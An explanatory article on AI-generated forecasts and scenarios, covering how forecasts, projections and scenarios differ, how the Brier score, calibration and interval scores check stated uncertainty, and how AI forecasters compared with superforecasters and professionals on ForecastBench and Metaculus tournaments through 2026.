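# AI-generated forecasts and scenarios: disclosure, stated uncertainty and over-trust

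## What are AI-generated forecasts and scenarios, and who relies on them?

An AI-generated forecast is a statement about the future that a computer system produces from data, usually as a probability or a range of values. An AI-generated scenario is a description of a possible future that such a system drafts so that planners can test their plans against it. Both practices predate AI. Economists have forecast prices for generations, and *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's leadership had already worked through a scenario of disrupted supply when the 1973 oil embargo came.

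Language models have made forecasts and scenarios much easier to produce. A small team can now generate probabilities for a long list of political questions, or draft many scenarios, and give them to ministers and fund managers who had no part in making them. How much these readers should trust a probability or scenario depends on what kind of statement it is and what kind of system produced it, and neither is obvious from the text.

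### Forecast, projection and scenario

In everyday use the words run together. The price of wheat, with made-up figures, shows how they differ.

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely a defined event or value is by a defined date, such as "There is a 25% chance that wheat will trade above €300 a tonne on 30 June 2027." Anyone can look up the price on 1 July. A single result is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because an event with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, but statisticians can score a record of many forecasts.

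A *projection* is a statement of what will happen if certain assumptions hold: "If no large exporter restricts sales, wheat will trade at about €240 a tonne on 30 June 2027." If a large exporter does restrict sales and the price rises to €350, the projection was not wrong, because its condition was not met. A reader who took it for a forecast had, without noticing, treated the assumption as certain.

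A *scenario* describes one possible future. It is usually one of a set and normally has no probability attached. For example, "Drought hits two exporting regions in the same summer. Their governments ban exports, importers hoard, and within ten weeks the price of grain doubles." A ministry can use this scenario to test whether its grain reserve would last, even if it doesn't know how likely the scenario is.

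Turning projections into a forecast takes one more ingredient, the probability of each set of assumptions. Say the chance of a price above €300 is 20% without an export ban and 70% with one, and the chance of a ban is 10%. Then:

P(above €300) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.25

The two conditional figures may come from careful modelling while the 10% is somebody's guess about politics. Both end up inside the same 25%.

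Scenarios are judged by different standards from forecasts, and Abdelwahed and colleagues collect five from the planning literature. Each story should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand, and challenging to what the organisation expects, and the futures in the set should differ in structure rather than vary one base case. Plausible means only that the story could happen. Planners treat the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and do not rank them, so a "most likely scenario" is in effect a forecast without a stated probability.

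Forecasts and scenarios can still be used together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which covers predictions about the arrival of very capable AI, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single numbers to plan around. It also recommends asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different level of investment or a different diplomatic course. The answers to these questions are projections, which suit a decision-maker who controls one of the conditions.

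### Three kinds of system

Numerical models learn from tables of past data. To forecast wheat prices, an analyst assembles decades of prices, harvests, stocks and rainfall, chooses an equation or a neural network that links them, and adjusts its parameters until it reproduces the past with small errors. The model then gives a central value for the future, with a range based on the size of its past errors or the spread of many simulated futures. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, notes that these methods do best where there is a lot of recurring data and no large disturbance, as with the weather. They do badly with news that their variables don't capture. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of a property next to a building that starts to tilt on shifting foundations. Anyone can see that the property's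 price will suffer, but it is hard to turn that fact into data that a statistical model can use.

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure, that outputs probabilities for future events. Alur and colleagues built one at a laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Their system gives several copies of an agent the same yes-or-no question. Each copy searches the news independently, chooses its next query based on what it has found, and ends with a probability. A supervising agent then reads all their reasoning, identifies where they disagree, runs further searches to settle those disagreements, and produces a single probability. Finally, a statistical correction moves that probability away from 50%.

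Each stage corrects a fault. Single runs were unstable because an agent could miss a key article, start from the wrong base rate (how often such events happen in general), or reach an odd estimate by chance. Taking the plain average of many runs helped a great deal. Having a language model merge the runs gave worse results than the plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers, so the team had the supervisor check facts instead. The final correction is for hedging, since the models tended to answer about 60% when the true probability was about 85%. A customer who asks only which language model is behind a forecast therefore won't learn about the search provider, the number of runs or the correction, which also affect the number.

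Language models also draft scenarios, a looser task in which a planner supplies a topic and some drivers of change and the model writes the stories. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes going further, with trees of linked events that would let users see which actions lead to better futures, but this idea is untested. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who propose a rival method, write that model-drafted scenarios read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts weaken them further. In their Shell example, an embargo needs a united oil cartel, so a story in which the cartel falls apart while its embargo holds contradicts itself. A reader can easily miss such a contradiction in fluent prose.

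Their own program, Polyscene, builds its stories without a language model. An analyst writes down the actors and which events can follow which, and a planning engine finds every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events, discarding any sequence that breaks a rule. Starting from relations among six countries as of January 2021, with a limit of five events, the program produced scenarios with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs, including all three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026. Hindsight makes this result less impressive, since people writing such rules in 2026 know what happened after 2021. A companion exercise on shipping included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of container lines from the Red Sea, but left out the factory stoppages of January 2024.

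Lu's results also give some reason not to infer probabilities from a story. Language models given the same news articles made worse predictions when asked for them inside a fictional narrative than when asked directly.

### What a stated range leaves out

Uncertainty about chance remains even when the model is right and its parameters are exact. For example, more data on past harvests will not reveal next June's weather in the wheat belt. Uncertainty about parameters comes from limited past data, and more data reduces it. Thirty harvests give only a rough idea of how sharply prices rise when a harvest falls short. There is also uncertainty about whether the model is right. It may leave out export bans, or assume that traders will behave next year as they did in calmer decades.

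Statisticians can add up chance and parameters. Return to the projection of €240, and suppose that chance alone gives a standard deviation of €60 and that doubt about the parameters contributes another €40. If the two are independent, the variances add:

total variance = 60² + 40² = 5,200, so the standard deviation is about €72

If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% prediction interval (a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten) runs from about €141 to €339 when the analyst counts only chance, and from about €121 to €359 when the analyst counts both sources of uncertainty. The probability of a price above €300 rises from 16% to 20%.

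The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. In the example above, the model left out the export ban, and adding it by hand raised the forecast from 20% to 25%. An analyst can make such a correction only for failures she has thought of, so even a wide, properly computed interval can be much too narrow. The problem is harder to see with a language-model forecaster because it gives a single probability. A forecast of 25% might reflect a well-measured frequency or almost no information. Disagreement among the agents is a partial clue, but agents that run on the same language model can all miss the same thing and still agree perfectly.

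Sometimes the people making a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Planners call this *deep uncertainty*. It is the usual argument for scenarios, because preparing for several futures may be better than publishing a number nobody can defend.

### Trusting too much and too little

*Over-trust* is believing an output more than its reliability warrants. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 5% chance of a price spike, but events it puts at 5% happen 15% of the time. The forecaster is badly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities do not match how often events happen. A grain buyer who believes the 5% figure over-trusts it. *Over-reliance* is acting on an output when it is wrong. The buyer over-relies on the forecast if she cancels a reserve purchase because of that figure.

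Whether a buyer believes a forecast does not settle whether she follows it. She may believe the 5% completely and still fill the reserve because the law requires it, or doubt it and follow it anyway because she has an hour to decide. The second case is close to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Under-use* is the opposite error of setting aside an output that is more reliable than whatever replaces it. A warning label that scares people away from a good forecaster also does harm, so a disclosure rule should be judged by its effect on both errors.

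### Who uses them

The broadest survey of AI use among planners is in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the OECD. In mid-2025 they surveyed 167 practitioners of strategic foresight, the organised exploration of possible futures, in 55 countries. Two-thirds, or roughly 110 people, already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% applied it to analysing trends and 63% to developing scenarios. Forecasting in the strict sense was rarer, at 33% even among civil-society organisations, which tended to do more of it than others.

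About half of the respondents used off-the-shelf tools, most commonly Copilot and ChatGPT, and only 12% used customised ones. Much of this scenario work therefore started in a general-purpose chatbot, without any of the additional components that Alur and colleagues found they needed.

The users were largely aware of AI's limitations. When the survey team sorted their reservations, 30% of mentions concerned the quality and trustworthiness of the output, and 12% concerned transparency, with practitioners complaining that hidden sources and reasoning turned their work into auditing. Another 10% concerned organisational and ethical issues, including over-reliance. These percentages are shares of mentions, not of people. Yet only 27% of users, about 30 people, said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for AI in foresight.

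The respondents came from three professional networks, run by the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation. They were not a random sample, so these percentages don't describe foresight workers in general. People who join such networks and answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The answers are also more than a year old.

The evidence for probability forecasts is thinner, and much of it comes from people with a commercial interest. Mantic, a London start-up that adapts other companies' language models for forecasting, raised $25 million in September 2026. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) quotes an investor on Mantic's board as saying that some companies and government agencies had already integrated its AI, and that hedge funds and trading firms were especially keen. Mantic declined to name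 any customer. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* adds that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with "likely scenarios" of regulation in its industry, another hybrid of forecast and scenario. In the same article, one of Mantic's founders said that customers use its forecasts when making trading decisions. Everyone the article quotes founded a forecasting company, so the accounts of the British work and the trading are both vendors' claims.

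The evidence is firmer for the American military, at least as a buyer. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, an entry in a contracts database, lists a 2020 agreement between the US Air Force and Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells "predictive" AI. The agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, with $146 million already committed. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, published an investigation of the company, *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. It also mentions a contract worth up to $200 million, which may be a separate one.

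Rhombus's chief executive has claimed that its platform forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead and almost to the day. POGO compared such claims with emails, military assessments and the accounts of officials and former employees, and concluded that the company often failed to deliver what it advertised. A former vice president has sued, alleging among other things that the firm mishandled classified information to make products it sold abroad seem more capable. Rhombus replied that an outside law firm had found nothing to corroborate his allegations. The contracts show that the military paid Rhombus, but not how often commanders acted on its predictions.

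The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* reports the claim by the company's chief executive that about 25,000 of some 32,000 predictions made in 2023, or 78%, were accurate. This figure also doesn't help much, because 78% could be excellent or worthless depending on the questions. If most were like "Will there be an attack on this border tomorrow?", answering "no" every time would score higher. To judge the figure, a buyer would need the list of questions, the probability given for each before the event, and the score of a simple alternative method on the same list.

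## How can a forecast's stated uncertainty be checked?

Even in the full record behind a claim such as Rhombus's 78%, any single result is weak evidence, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. If one doesn't happen, the result favours a rival forecast of 30%, but only by odds of seven to three. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

A long record is much more informative. If 100 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, between 61 and 79 of them will happen about 19 times in 20. A total of 50 would occur less than once in ten thousand such records, so if a vendor gave each event a 70% chance and only 50 happened, the stated probabilities were almost certainly wrong.

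### The Brier score

The standard way of scoring such a record comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scoring rule that forecasters could not game. He complained that under earlier rules it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather.

Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between them over N forecasts:

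Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier also counted the squared gap for "no rain", so his scores are twice as large as modern ones.

The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is b and states p. The score she expects is

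b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

She can't change the last term. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when p = b, so her best policy is to state what she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds work on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and their paper *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* shows that unsquared gaps would instead reward her for overstating her confidence. She would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

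Now take ten forecasts, all at 90%, of which seven come true:

Brier score = (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25

This score is no better than the score for saying 50% every time. The three misses account for nearly all of it. If the forecaster had said 70% each time, the score would have been (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

### How many forecasts are enough

Ten forecasts are too few to convict anyone of overconfidence, though. A forecaster whose 90% really means 90% gets seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time:

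P(7 or fewer) = 1 − P(8) − P(9) − P(10) = 1 − 0.194 − 0.387 − 0.349 = 0.07

Checking only ten forecasts will also miss many poorly calibrated forecasters. If events given a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, the forecaster will still get eight or more out of ten right 38% of the time. With 100 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster has less than a one in ten million chance of getting 70 or fewer right, so a score that low is strong evidence of poor calibration.

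Low probabilities take more forecasts to check. In the earlier example, the AI forecaster's 5% events happen 15% of the time, so 20 such forecasts should produce about three events instead of one. But a calibrated forecaster would also see three or more about 8% of the time. Reliably telling the two apart would take about 200 forecasts, with 30 events expected instead of ten.

A short record can also make an overconfident forecaster look better than a well-calibrated one. Suppose five independent events each have a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 90% for each while another says 100%. There is a 59% chance that all five happen, in which case the second forecaster scores better, although she would score worse over a long run. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author did well on a set of about a dozen questions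 after giving many of the events roughly 20% where the crowd gave 40%. None of those events happened, which the author attributes partly to luck. The essay warns that ranking people by their best finishes would reward overconfidence. A buyer who sees only a vendor's best tournament results has the same problem.

Each fortnightly round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, but Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that they still need about 50 days of predictions for a reliable estimate. They keep new models off the leaderboard until then.

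All these calculations assume the forecasts are independent. A hundred forecasts of grain prices in a hundred countries over one summer are not independent, because a single export ban could make most of them miss at once. Seventy hits out of 100 would therefore be much weaker evidence of overconfidence.

### Reliability diagrams

A buyer will usually want to know at which probabilities a forecaster goes wrong, which the Brier score doesn't show because it is a single number. Analysts use a reliability diagram for this. They sort the forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plot one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of those events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points follow a flatter line, below the diagonal at high probabilities and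 above it at low ones.

Brier published an early version of this check, a table of 85 rain forecasts grouped into five bins by stated probability. From the lowest bin to the highest, it rained 7%, 10%, 29%, 40% and 50% of the time, though the highest bin held forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain throughout, so lower probabilities would have scored better. This is not quite overconfidence, which would have made the low forecasts too low.

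The appearance of a reliability diagram depends on how many bins the forecasts are grouped into. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 86 days of the 2016 rainy season. For one forecasting method, switching between nine, ten and eleven bins changed the diagram drastically. This is unsurprising when bins average fewer than ten forecasts each, but it means a vendor could choose the number of bins that makes its forecasts look best.

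Their remedy is to have an algorithm choose the bins instead of the analyst. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises, until no such falls remain. Each merged group is a bin. The team also draws a band around the diagonal to show how far the points could stray from it by chance alone. They compute the band by simulating outcomes many times as if every stated probability were correct, and redrawing the diagram each time. Points inside a 90% band are not evidence of miscalibration. The band is wide when there are few forecasts, so readers of a diagram without one can mistake noise for miscalibration.

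Tests of AI forecasters often reduce the diagram to one number, the *expected calibration error*. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) group forecasts into ten equal bins and average the gaps between stated and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. This number has the same problem with bins as the diagram. The paper reports it beside the Brier score because a forecaster can earn a good Brier score by separating likely from unlikely events well, yet still be overconfident.

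This matters to anyone who weighs a probability against costs. If filling a grain reserve costs a tenth of the loss from a price spike, the buyer should fill it whenever the chance of a spike is above 10%. Whenever the forecast is 5% but the true chance is 15%, she will wrongly leave the reserve unfilled, even if the forecasts correctly rank the dangerous months above the safe ones.

### Calibrated but useless

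Calibration isn't enough either. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. To see what is missing, statisticians split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the *calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate. It is large when the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and it lowers the score. *Base uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is now the base rate. It depends only on the questions and equals the score for stating the base rate every time.

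The table shows three ways of forecasting the same 20 events, of which 14 happen.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten (nine happen), 50% for ten (five happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can get a Brier score of 0.21, but getting down to 0.17 takes knowledge of the particular events. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an extreme case in which two forecasters are both essentially perfectly calibrated, yet one scores 0 and the other 0.25. It concludes that calibration is the wrong test for identifying experts.

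Base uncertainty also makes a Brier score hard to interpret by itself. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that the score's scale shifts with the base rate. If attacks happen on 5% of the days in question, forecasting 5% every day scores 0.0475. A vendor could therefore advertise a Brier score below 0.05 for forecasts that show no skill.

Good forecasting organisations can fail this comparison. In the Niamey data, rain forecasts from the European weather centre's model, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call world-leading, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 the base rate would have scored. The model had some resolution (0.044), but its calibration error (0.066) more than cancelled it. A purely statistical method scored 0.206. The comparison is a little harsh, because nobody knew that season's exact base rate in advance. But splitting the score shows what the total hides, that the model's forecasts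 carried real information about rain and their probabilities needed correcting.

Decomposing a Brier score works best when the same kind of event, such as rain, is forecast repeatedly. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the method does not transfer easily to records that mix topics and time horizons, as most AI forecasters' records do. On a mixed record, a forecaster can score well on resolution just by knowing that a ceasefire next week is less likely than a central bank leaving its rate unchanged. Overconfidence about politics can also offset excessive caution about prices, so that the reliability diagram looks acceptable. A buyer who needs grain forecasts should therefore ask for the forecaster's record on that topic.

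### Checking ranges

When the forecast is a quantity, the equivalent of calibration is *coverage*, the share of prediction intervals that contain the true value. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, they are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If they contain it 99% of the time, they are too wide. As before, small samples prove little, so a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value seven times out of ten may not be overconfident.

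Coverage alone is easy to fake. A forecaster could give nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, and achieve 90%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the *interval score*, which also charges for width. For a 90% interval from l to u and a true value y,

interval score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

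A lower score is better. The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes the interval is allowed to miss, here 0.1. Raising the upper end by €1 always adds €1 to the score, but it reduces the penalty by €20 whenever the price ends up above the new end, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of that is more than one in 20. The best interval therefore leaves exactly a 5% chance on each side and contains the price 90% of the time, as a 90% interval should.

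The two wheat intervals from earlier, €141 to €339 and €121 to €359, show the trade-off. If wheat ends at €240, the narrow interval scores 198 and the wide one 238. If an export ban sends wheat to €350, the wide interval still scores 238, but the price is €11 above the narrow interval, which scores 198 + 220 = 418.

Some forecasters state a whole distribution, meaning a probability for every possible value. The *continuous ranked probability score* checks such forecasts by comparing, at each value, the stated probability that the outcome would be at or below that value with 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. It squares these differences and adds them up over all values. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected a median and 11 intervals from each team and scored them with a weighted sum of interval scores, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score.

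Two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two invented forecasts, which can be read as predicting the number of hospital beds needed on a given day. One is centred on 60 beds with a broad spread, the other on 80 with a narrower spread, and the actual number is 190. The broad forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to exactly 190. The forecast centred on 80 does better on the weighted interval score because it was generally closer. A hospital that prepared for that forecast's 95th percentile would have had 128 beds, against 118 under the other. Closeness seems the better criterion for a hospital planner, but the logarithmic score is the more cautious choice if a single confident miss would be ruinous. Because the choice depends on how the forecast will be used, the buyer should pick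 the score before seeing the results.

A good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that a forecaster's ranges are reliable. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts about a simulated world, some AI models ranked well by Brier score but lower on the score for distributions. The main ForecastBench has asked only yes-or-no questions. A scenario that gives neither a probability nor a range can't be scored by any of these methods.

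### ForecastBench's Brier Index

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported its results mainly as a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The square root undoes the squaring, and the subtraction makes higher scores better. Perfect foresight scores 100, and saying 50% every time scores 50. The three forecasters in the table score 50, 54 and 59. Someone who gave 59% to everything that happened and 41% to everything that didn't would also score 59.

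Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51, so the Index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. The square root also makes gaps between scores look smaller. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converts scores of 80.3 and 75.8 back into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. The second Brier score is about 50% higher, though the Index scores differ by only 4.5 points. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, who had the better score, but the conversion is correct.

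Unlike the Brier score, the Index does not always reward honest probabilities. The Institute first claimed that it did, then published a correction after readers pointed out the error. On a single question, the Index amounts to the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which favours claims of certainty. This distortion shrinks as questions accumulate and is already small with ten independent ones. It does not affect rankings, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the root.

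Comparing forecasters who answered different questions is harder. A forecaster with no skill could get a raw Index of 78 just by stating the base rate for the rare attacks above. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the formula. The Institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score on that question, then adds back the average difficulty of the pool. It uses the market's squared error as the difficulty of questions taken from prediction markets, and uses all the forecasters' results to estimate the difficulty of questions generated from datasets.

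The average difficulty changes as more questions are settled, so a published Index can change even when the forecasts behind it stay the same. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, shows this with the superforecasters, who forecast only once, in July 2024. Their error on market questions has stayed 0.0173 below the market's, but their Index on those questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty rose from about 0.056 to 0.077. A buyer comparing a vendor's Index with the superforecasters' should therefore take both from the same day's leaderboard.

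## How accurate are AI forecasters on real events?

Judging by live tests, the best AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled human professionals on questions that settle within a few months. In a live test, everyone forecasts before the events happen, so no forecaster can have seen the outcome. Two of these tests, ForecastBench and a series of tournaments on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, compare AI systems with strong human forecasters. Humans used to lead in both, but by summer 2026 the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

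These results come from a few specialised systems, and what ForecastBench measures is still disputed. Much of the earlier evidence for AI forecasters is even weaker because it came from backtests, which test forecasters on events whose outcomes the tester already knows.

### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from four platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances. A program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict.

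The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in scored tournaments, who answered a single round of questions in July 2024. They never saw the questions that today's systems answer, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for question difficulty.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A July 2026 blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, prompted the check. The top system, from a developer called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from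 xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the value below which researchers usually call a gap real.

Failing to find a gap between AI and superforecasters does not show that there is none. Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and they carry as much weight in the overall score as 521 dataset questions. With so few market questions, a modest human lead could easily go undetected.

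Cassi's system resembles the Bridgewater one described earlier. It breaks each question into smaller ones before searching, and combines forecasts from several language models.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 4.5 points on the Brier Index, but by August Cassi led them by 76.6 to 75.6. Cassi's average squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower. Both of these differences are uncertain by about 0.017 either way, so Cassi's lead is very weak evidence that it forecasts better than the superforecasters.

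AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions earlier, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions and ranks new entries after about ten days. The Institute considers these early rankings fairly stable, but Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard in March, and only one still did in April.

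### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval, Metaculus' series of AI tournaments, has people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, unlike ForecastBench. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Metaculus picked ten professional forecasters for their records on the platform, and they answered 99 of the questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' answers.

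Metaculus ranked all the bots on the questions the professionals did not answer and chose the top ten for the bot team. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and compared how much probability each team gave the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

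| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score, and its interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck. The further step to −0.26 could easily be chance, and the summer interval is wide enough that either side could be clearly better.

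The near-tie also applies only to the two teams of ten. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as bad as the best bots of 2024. A buyer therefore can't assume that an AI forecaster is as good as professionals. A good general-purpose model isn't enough to reach the top either. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which gave GPT-5.1 a news search and a prompt of about 30 lines, came 18th of 173 in spring.

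That difference may explain why the gap closed earlier than projected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professionals on its benchmark by mid-2027. The benchmark's main leaderboard tests models with one standard prompt. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that adding good components improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

FutureEval's software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's allowed range, so bots that produce them avoid the penalty for their worst errors. Metaculus has seen such forecasts mostly from weaker models. The contest is fair because the website also stops humans from entering them, but a company using a bot might have no such check, and FutureEval's scores don't reflect this risk.

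In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars in, by his estimate, less than 150 hours. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

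The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because the humans who enter aren't necessarily the best available. Its scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favors a program that can check the news at any hour. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the subject. But a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close.

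AI forecasters would matter to buyers even if they were only as accurate as human forecasters, because they can be cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### The 2024 baseline and the choice of questions

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the most complete case against the claim that AI forecasters are as accurate as human ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it loses business if buyers believe that claim, but readers can check its arguments against the data.

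Good Judgment objects first to comparing improving machines with a human record from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. The Institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time and has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that a new round with the same design would repeat the flaw.

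The adjustment also assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now. Dominus checked whether the humans happened to get an easier mix of questions and found that correcting for this barely changed their score.

FutureEval avoids most of this problem, since its professionals answer current questions and can discuss them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus, noting that Metaculus's professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". The spring and summer 2026 results no longer support that. Good Judgment's own teams, which work over weeks and update their forecasts repeatedly, may still be better than Metaculus's professionals. Good Judgment says AI has not matched its superforecasters in its client work, but adds that the sample is small.

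Some readers think the ForecastBench comparison is unfair to AI models. One, commenting on the announcement by Bastani and colleagues, pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's individual forecasts. This objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also objects that many questions reward looking things up. This is clearly true of the dataset questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that about half of an early pool of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflict. The Institute agrees that dataset questions suit language models and treats market questions as the better test of judgement, but Good Judgment finds the same weakness in market questions. The Institute's examples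 included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases provide much of the information needed to answer both.

An AI forecaster's ability to look things up is useful to a ministry that wants next month's petrol price. It helps less when a buyer has an unusual question and little data, such as whether a new military government will honour its predecessor's port contract. Few questions in these tests are like that, so the results provide little evidence of how accurately AI forecasters answer them.

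### Lucky winners

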